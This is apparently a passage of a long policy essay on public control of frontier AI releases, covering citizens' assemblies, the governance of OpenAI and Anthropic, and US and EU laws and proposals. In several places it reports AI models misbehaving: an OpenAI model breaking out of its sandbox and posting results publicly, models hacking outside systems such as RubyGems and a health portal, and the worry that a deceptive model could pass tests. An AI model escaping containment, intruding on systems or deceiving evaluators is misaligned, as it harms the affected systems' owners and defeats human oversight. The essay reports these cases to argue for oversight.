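Each Snohomish member received $500, or about $12.50 an hour, so paying all 40 would have cost $20,000. Five foundations supported the project. A national assembly costs far more. France's climate convention of 2019–20, which had 150 members, cost over €5 million. A global assembly would also need flights and interpreters, and might cost tens of millions. That is still little compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright dispute. The source of the money is a bigger problem than the amount, because a funder that dislikes one assembly's results can decline to pay for the next.

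A more serious objection is that assemblies are slow. More than ten months passed between the KNKX report that helped to prompt the Snohomish assembly and the day its members presented their recommendations. Anthropic took 15 weeks from first using Mythos Preview internally to selling Fable 5. But the assembly itself needed only three weekends, and most of the remaining time was spent on preparation. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several parallel juries, each covering one part of the problem, such as safety or economic change, and argues that they could reconvene very quickly. Members who had already learned the basics could meet within days of a new development. The longer they served, however, the more they would become insiders whom companies could court, so organisers would have to replace some of them regularly.

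An assembly can also meet too early. The Effective Altruism Forum post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a global climate assembly in the early 1970s that declared air pollution important and climate change a problem for the distant future. Politicians could have cited that conclusion for years. An assembly on AI could make the same mistake about a danger that few people have heard of, which is a reason to give its conclusions an expiry date.

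The objection about capture is that the organiser chooses the question, the speakers and the facilitators. Supporters of lotteries say that random selection protects an assembly from lobbying, and it does make the membership hard to pack, but it doesn't limit these choices. In Snohomish, members who wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres complained that facilitators kept steering them back to the county's own use of AI. They wrote their environmental proposals in their own time and eventually got them into an appendix. One speaker ran a company, Civic Marketplace, that later supported a favourable article about the assembly. Neither fact shows that anyone rigged the outcome, but a developer with billions at stake could deliberately use facilitators and speakers to influence an assembly.

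Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, was pleased that different groups of members came up with similar ideas. The similarity suggests that the ideas didn't depend on who sat at which table, but it can't rule out influence by the organiser, because every table had heard the same speakers. A better check would be two assemblies on the same question, with different organisers who choose their speakers separately. If both reach the same answer, it is much less likely that either organiser produced it. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses and add questions to the agenda. A developer shouldn't choose the speakers for an assembly on its own models.

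### Values beforehand, review afterwards

Many of the remaining objections depend on when an assembly meets and what it has to do. A post titled *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks that are often grouped together as AI governance. Assemblies would handle those that need judgement about values, and specialists would handle those that need technical knowledge or an immediate answer.

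| Task | Assembly | Experts and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk to bear | Decides after hearing evidence | Estimate the risks and explain the uncertainty |
| Finding the cause of a technical incident | Stays out | Investigate quickly, with access to secret details |
| Responding to an emergency | Sets the limits in advance | Act within those limits |
| Judging whether institutions behaved properly | Reviews their conduct afterwards | Reconstruct what happened |

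After OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox and posted results on a public site, engineers had to find the cause and decide whether to pause it. A citizens' assembly could not have helped with that. But it could have decided a year earlier that a developer must report any such escape to a regulator within, say, three days, and must not resume use until someone outside the company had checked the repair. Afterwards, it could have reviewed whether OpenAI had followed those rules.

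This division also makes secrecy less of a problem. By the time members review a decision about a software flaw, the maintainers may have fixed the flaw, which would make it much less dangerous to describe. Some information, such as how to make a pathogen, must stay secret for longer, and the assembly would still need a trusted summary in those cases.

Expertise is harder to separate from values than the table suggests. The Snohomish members who argued about error rates of 5% and 15% were making a value judgement, but neither number means much until someone defines an error. A county might tolerate a translation tool that words 15% of its sentences clumsily, but it shouldn't tolerate an emergency system that misjudges 5% of heart attacks. An expert can explain the difference and measure each kind of error, and the members can then set a separate limit for each use. The assembly's final proposal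 partly does this by tying the frequency of audits to a system's level of risk.

Limits written in advance also have to be specific enough to apply. If an assembly says only that safety should come first, a developer can claim that almost any release complies. France's climate convention had an advantage because the government gave it a numerical target, to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. An assembly on AI could set a similarly testable limit, such as the share of hospitals that must have repaired a flaw before a model that can exploit it goes on general sale.

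French President Emmanuel Macron had said he would pass on the convention's proposals unfiltered, but he rejected three of the 149 straight away, and the government and parliament weakened others. The members had no way to hold him to his promise. An assembly that reviews a developer's conduct would be in the same position unless a law or contract already specified the consequences of a bad finding, such as the company losing permission to use the model until it has fixed the problem.

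## Building public control into the company

Macron's promise to the French climate convention had no legal force. A company can make a stronger promise by changing its own rules so that someone other than its managers and investors can block a release. That power is weak if managers can replace the people who hold it, withhold information from them or ignore them without consequence. The main ways to grant this power differ on each of these points.

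| Device | Who appoints | Who can remove | What they get to see | Who can enforce the duty in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors choose their successors | Usually their fellow directors | Whatever the company gives its parent | The state's attorney general |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders elect the directors | Shareholders | Anything the directors ask managers for | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
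| Trust that appoints directors | Trustees choose their successors | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a term | What the trust's agreement with the company allows | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Board seats for workers or the public | Employees by vote; the public by lottery or through a council | Whoever appointed them, if the rules allow it | The same papers as other directors | In Germany, workers and unions; elsewhere, whoever the rules name |
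| Public shareholding | A government or public fund | Voters, indirectly | Published accounts, unless the fund has a board seat | The fund, as a shareholder |
| Binding promise to an outside body | Whoever the contract names | Whoever the contract names | What the contract allows | The parties to the contract |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

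This duty allows directors to be cautious but gives the public almost no way to insist on caution. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, so 24,097 would be enough. A hospital that lost its records after a reckless release could not sue under this duty, even though directors must weigh its interests. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this corporate form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. OpenAI tried to address this with a nonprofit, and Anthropic with a trust.

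### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Whatever its legal powers, a board can refuse a release only if it knows about it beforehand.

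OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for a replacement. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had also been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*.

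An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, so the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous model. The episode is still the best evidence of how such an attempt might go. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued at a company the nonprofit didn't control. The directors also explained themselves so briefly that outsiders had little reason to take their side.

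### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little real control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage because they supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. They agreed not to object on several conditions:

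- The foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require safety measures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
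- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release is an improvement on 2023, when the board's main recourse was to dismiss the chief executive. Employees might accept a three-month delay to one model much more readily than the loss of a leader they liked.

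A release still goes ahead unless the committee chooses to act. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether it is safe enough to release. Requiring the committee's written consent for each major release would prevent a release from going ahead by default. It would also make it hard for managers to launch a model before the committee had heard of it.

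Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they may have to overrule a decision they approved as company directors. Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, and neither does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a delay that hurts the company would also leave less money for the foundation's charitable work.

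### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Buyers get one vote per share, but the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they win even if every other shareholder opposes them. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast its votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

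The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The founders' share decides the other three seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected two of those three directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. The offering therefore moved power from investors to founders, with shareholders' agreement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change.

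*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes its original terms. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but it may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly excessive cost. The company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can go to court to enforce the trust. The people "materially affected" by Anthropic's conduct can't, although the trustees are supposed to look after their interests.

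### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, has a new model that would bring in $3 billion a quarter. The directors elected by the trust want to hold it back for 90 days so outside testers can examine it. The founders want to sell it now, and so does Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist and the third director outside the trust's control.

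The trustees can't order a delay themselves and have to work through the directors they elected. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make release decisions. The board of a Delaware company can take over almost any business decision, but its members would have to learn of the planned launch in time to vote on it.

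| Who is on the board | For delay | For release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors, united | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Only three of them, because one seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |
| All four, but one sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Release |

The middle row describes the board in October 2026, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The trust can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. loops found the tie-breaking rule in the company's charter from before the offering. If Anthropic has kept the rule, Dario Amodei would settle the dispute in his own favour.

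Even with a full board, the trust needs all four of its directors to hold firm. If each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, all four would hold firm only about 66% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, that would fall to about 41%.

The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, but they have another way to influence who holds one of the trust's four seats, the "designated" seat. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to TechCrunch reporting retold in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, a founder and the sister of fellow founder Dario Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains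 that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

If the designated director changes sides, the trust can try to replace them. But if the committee refuses and employees vote to keep the director, the model goes on sale by four votes to three. The trust therefore has firm control of only three seats, one short of a majority, and controls the fourth only when the committee or the staff agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

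An employee with $5 million in Anthropic shares would lose $500,000 if news of the delay cut the price by 10%, and might vote against it for that reason. But employees could also vote to keep the delay. Axios found that many of them already doubted the safety of Anthropic's strongest internal models, and someone who thinks a model is dangerous may care more about that than about the share price. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to influence the board, while Anthropic has given its employees a vote on certain questions.

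If the delay won anyway, the board could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive for refusing to carry it out, though the founders could keep him on as a director. He and the staff could then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did. An investor who sued over the lost revenue would probably lose, because directors of a public benefit corporation may put people's safety ahead of profit. The company's legal structure would therefore allow the delay, but it would last only as long as the founders and staff preferred obeying it to leaving.

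If no majority of the founders can agree, their votes are cast in proportion to those of ordinary shareholders, so a split would shift power to investors, not the public. The founders can give up their control ten years after the offering, and it ends automatically if fewer than three of them remain. 凤凰网 reports that the trust would then continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders voted to end it.

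### Guardians of a mission

The public wouldn't control Anthropic even if the trust won every dispute. The company's executives picked the first five trustees, according to the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and trustees have chosen their successors since. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and the newest member, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty. The trustees are serious people with no financial stake in the outcome, but the public didn't elect them and can't remove them. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

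Trustees who guard a company's mission can sincerely disagree with the public about what that mission requires. In the 2026 polls, most Americans wanted more caution, but a trustee who believes a new model will speed up cancer research might conclude that humanity's long-term benefit requires releasing it quickly. The trust would then have to overrule most of the public to do its job.

The directors of OpenAI's foundation are also guardians whom nobody outside OpenAI elected. Voters can remove the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but those states together have about 40 million people, a small fraction of the number who use ChatGPT. The attorneys general can also enforce only the conditions in the agreement, which don't require OpenAI to ask the public when to release a model.

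### Seats for workers and the public

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* sets out ways to give more people a say inside AI companies. It treats Anthropic's trust as a promising early step that is still unproven against shareholder pressure.

One option is to give employees seats on the board. German companies with more than 2,000 employees give half the seats on their supervisory boards to workers' representatives, but the chair, whom shareholders can effectively choose, has an extra vote to break ties. Another option is to give employees' shares more votes. The biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks gave employee shares ten times the votes of ordinary ones when it went public in 2021. Employees know about risks that outsiders can't see. However, the Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may lack the information to make company-wide decisions and can't always be relied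 on to act in the public interest when large sums are at stake. The revolt at OpenAI showed both employees' power and their conflict of interest.

To give the public a say, the project proposes a stakeholder council of experts and ordinary people, with rotating membership. Companies could refer their most contentious decisions to the council, and its answers might or might not be binding. A citizens' assembly could choose the members instead of the company.

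The council could also hold a seat on the board. A single director can't usually block anything, but the council's director would have the deciding vote in the dispute above if the council took over one of the four seats that Anthropic's trust fills. If it took one of the founders' three seats instead, the trust could lose one of its own directors' votes and still win. In either seat, the public's director would see the same test results as the rest of the board.

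That director would have to keep most board papers confidential, though, and would owe a legal duty to the company rather than to the council that chose them. They couldn't describe a problem to the council and ask what to do, so the council would have to give general instructions in advance, such as opposing any release until outside testers have finished. It would learn only later whether its director had followed them.

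Companies could also set up what the project calls evaluation juries, which would score how serious a test result is. For example, a company might promise to delay any model whose median score was above 7 out of 10. The jurors would be experts in the relevant field, so they would add independent judgement to release decisions but would not involve the public.

### Public ownership

In principle, the public can also buy a stake in the company. If a public pension fund had bought all 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering, for about $81 billion, it would own roughly 5% of the company but have only about 3% of the votes, because the founders' share carries more than half. The fund couldn't delay a model, though it could sue over the balance of interests and collect any dividends.

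Ownership can also spread wealth without spreading control. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a plan Anthropic announced in October 2026 to put 5% of its shares into a fund that could support charities or its mission in other ways. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but the recipients would gain no say over what Anthropic releases.

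A golden share may be worth almost nothing, but its holder can veto certain decisions. *Shared Code* suggests giving one to an outside organisation as an emergency brake, to be used if the company seriously violated its mission. In 2025 the US government took a golden share in the steelmaker US Steel that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A golden share over frontier releases would give its holder much more power than a 5% stake, but its democratic value would depend on who held it. A president could use it to stop a dangerous model, or to punish a company that had refused to work on surveillance.

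The Collective Intelligence Project notes that a company that doesn't set up a trust early may be unable to do so later without upsetting powerful stakeholders. It cites the online marketplace Etsy, which investors pressured into giving up its plan to become a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's founders were able to negotiate their special share because investors badly wanted to own the company. The founders could have used the same bargaining power to get a public seat.

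### A promise that someone can enforce

A company can keep its board unchanged and promise to obey an outside body on particular questions, as Meta does with its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. If the promise is only a published policy, the company can usually change it. A contract is stronger because the other party can sue. For example, a developer could sign a contract with an independent foundation that convenes citizens' assemblies, agreeing not to sell any model that can exploit unknown software flaws until the developer meets an assembly's conditions.

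The contract would need to set out the remedy for a breach as carefully as the developer's promise. If it provided only for damages of $100 million, a developer expecting $3 billion a quarter from the model would pay the damages and release it. The contract should therefore allow the foundation to seek a court order stopping the release, and it should give the foundation's own experts access to the model beforehand. The foundation's leaders would also need protection from the developer, which might otherwise fund the foundation, choose its directors or persuade it to waive the conditions.

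### Faster and better informed than a regulator?

Defenders of these internal bodies usually argue that they know more than a regulator and can act faster. OpenAI's committee doesn't need a new statute to halt a release, and it can look at a model months before the public hears of it. It can also require a change that is too small or too technical for any law to cover.

The claim about knowledge is stronger than the claim about speed. The June order against Fable 5 showed that an official with the right powers can act quickly. But the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was, and people inside the company could have examined the tests themselves.

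They would also have had reasons to keep quiet about what they found. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often its committee has considered halting a release, or why it chose not to. The company could publish each request to delay a model, along with the committee's decision and reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but answer to someone else, could check that nothing important was missing.

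Even an excellent internal body can stop only its own company. If Anthropic's board held back a model for 90 days, customers could move to a rival's similar model, and the board would know that when it voted. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will take the other steps to pace frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

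## Putting release decisions under law

If Anthropic will take some steps only when its rivals do, a law can help by binding all of them at once. A developer that has to delay a dangerous model then loses no customers to domestic rivals, because they face the same rule. A law can also give power over releases to people the company didn't choose. How much control the public gains depends on who can block a release, on what grounds and by what deadline, and on who can challenge the decision.

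| Type of law | Who can say no | Grounds | Timing | Who can usually appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Nobody; officials can punish missing or false reports | The developer failed to publish or report something | After the failure | The developer |
| Outside testing | Nobody, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result | Test results | Usually before release | The developer |
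| Licensing | A regulator | The developer hasn't shown that the model meets a standard | Before release | The developer |
| Power to block | A regulator or a court | Officials have shown that the model is too dangerous | Before or after release | The developer |
| Ban | The legislature | The model has a forbidden ability | Before anyone builds it | Anyone the ban affects, by challenging the law itself |

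Licensing and blocking laws have opposite results when the regulator doesn't act. If developers finish twelve models in a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine eight, the other four have to wait under a licensing law but are released unexamined under a blocking law. Licensing therefore suits releases that nobody can undo, such as those of open-weight models, while blocking causes less needless delay when most models are harmless.

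The appeal rights in the last column favor developers. A developer can appeal against a refusal, but a hospital that thinks the regulator was too lenient usually can't appeal against an approval. A legislature could change that, as American legislatures have by letting environmental groups challenge permits in court.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an office to oversee them.

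The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Can officials remove a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
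| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| AI Act (EU) | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

For a large company, a $1 million fine is much smaller than a fine of 3% of annual revenue. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

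The state laws mainly give people information. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The EU's law is stronger because the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The law's duties also mostly concern models that companies put on the European market, so California's government may learn more than the Commission about a model that a company uses only internally.

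Regulators can remain uninformed even when companies have a duty to report incidents. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The article attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. A model breaking into a computer could be an important warning even if it does little damage, but a rule based on damage may not require anyone to report it.

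### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he once preferred disclosure to stronger rules. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules like those the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify aircraft.

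The framework that Amodei's company published with the essay would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, protect the models from theft and pay for an independent evaluation. The government could "block or deter" a dangerous deployment, with fines that would increase with a company's global revenue and repeated violations.

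According to The Decoder, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to keep companies from choosing a lenient evaluator.

"Block or deter" combines two different powers. If the government can block a model, it makes the final decision. If it can only deter, by fining the company afterwards, the company still decides and may conclude the fine is worth paying.

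The comparison with aircraft is useful, but it overstates how well regulators could oversee AI. Engineers understand fairly well why aircraft crash, and certified designs change slowly. But frontier models change every few months, and there is no agreed test for whether one will escape control. Outside testing can also fail, as it has in aviation. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

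### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

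The word "imminent" could exclude serious dangers. A 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $20 billion, 20 times the bill's threshold, but a judge might well decide that a disaster this unlikely isn't imminent.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Both would require independent evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The court would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy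 group Encode noted that nothing told the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and with addressing automated AI research and models that escape containment.

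An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That claim is hard to accept, at least on the rules for evaluators, because the framework called for standards and a system for assigning evaluators to prevent companies from choosing lenient ones, and the draft had neither. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

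### Amodei's November principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for considerably more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the proposals, one of which is the waiting period before a new model can help to build its successor. The others are:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
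- **Testing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give outside assessors roughly the same access as employees to its safety practices and risk controls.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

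Power over training and internal use is the most important addition, because a law that covers only releases can't regulate a company's best model if the company never releases it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive" judgements.

Embedded evaluators could make that power usable, because officials can't block a training run they don't know about. An outside tester sees the model the company submits, while someone with an employee's access might notice that staff are using a stronger one. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. A law would still have to specify who appoints them and whom they must tell about problems, because an evaluator whom the company can dismiss, and who may report only to its managers, gives the public little protection.

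### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators or lawmakers to serve its interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asks who would benefit most from the rules.

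The usual worry is that a large company can easily afford rules that would severely hurt a small one. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company earning as much as Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it, while one earning $500 million would spend 4%. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by exempting companies below its thresholds. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a small research budget would be exempt, though it might have to comply just as it began to compete with the leading companies.

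Amodei's main reply is that voluntary good behaviour isn't enough, because one careless company can put everyone at risk. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote. That is a good reason for a law, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's version is the right one.

The October draft suggests that capture may take another form. Its most questionable provisions would have protected every frontier developer from the government, rather than protecting Anthropic from start-ups. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That fear is understandable after the June order against Fable 5. But legislators should treat any company's draft as evidence from an interested party and check who could stop a release under it.

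### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

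A ban has a democratic advantage because elected representatives would vote on whether anyone should build the technology. Every other type of law in the table leaves that decision to developers unless officials find a problem with a particular model. A ban also doesn't depend on a test that a deceptive model might pass.

A ban on superintelligence is hard to define. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the law has to forbid abilities that might lead to it, and today's products may already have some of them. A broad list of abilities would ban useful tools, which is the objection in Reason's title, while a narrow one would let a developer build something dangerous that isn't on it. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

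### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, the president and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Five of the executives came from frontier model developers: Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk (xAI). The sixth was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

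The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems.
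2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The document adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports.

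The accord contains no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord also doesn't specify a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, so an auditor could find that all the controls were working while the company released a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

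Similar promises had already been in place for three years. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to internal and external security testing, some of it by independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The accord improves on those promises by adding a board committee and clearer duties to fix problems, but each company chooses its own auditor and directors.

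*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the signing of the accord and a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It also reports that Sacks announced the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

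The closest thing to a legal sanction is probably the Federal Trade Commission's general power to act against companies that deceive consumers. But a promise of "robust" controls is vague, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken it.

### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

In June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came from conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. According to Stan, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

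The request may have been wise, since officials can know about threats that a company doesn't, and a short preview is a mild restriction. It was also a form of government control, because officials from an elected administration, rather than OpenAI, would decide who got the model.

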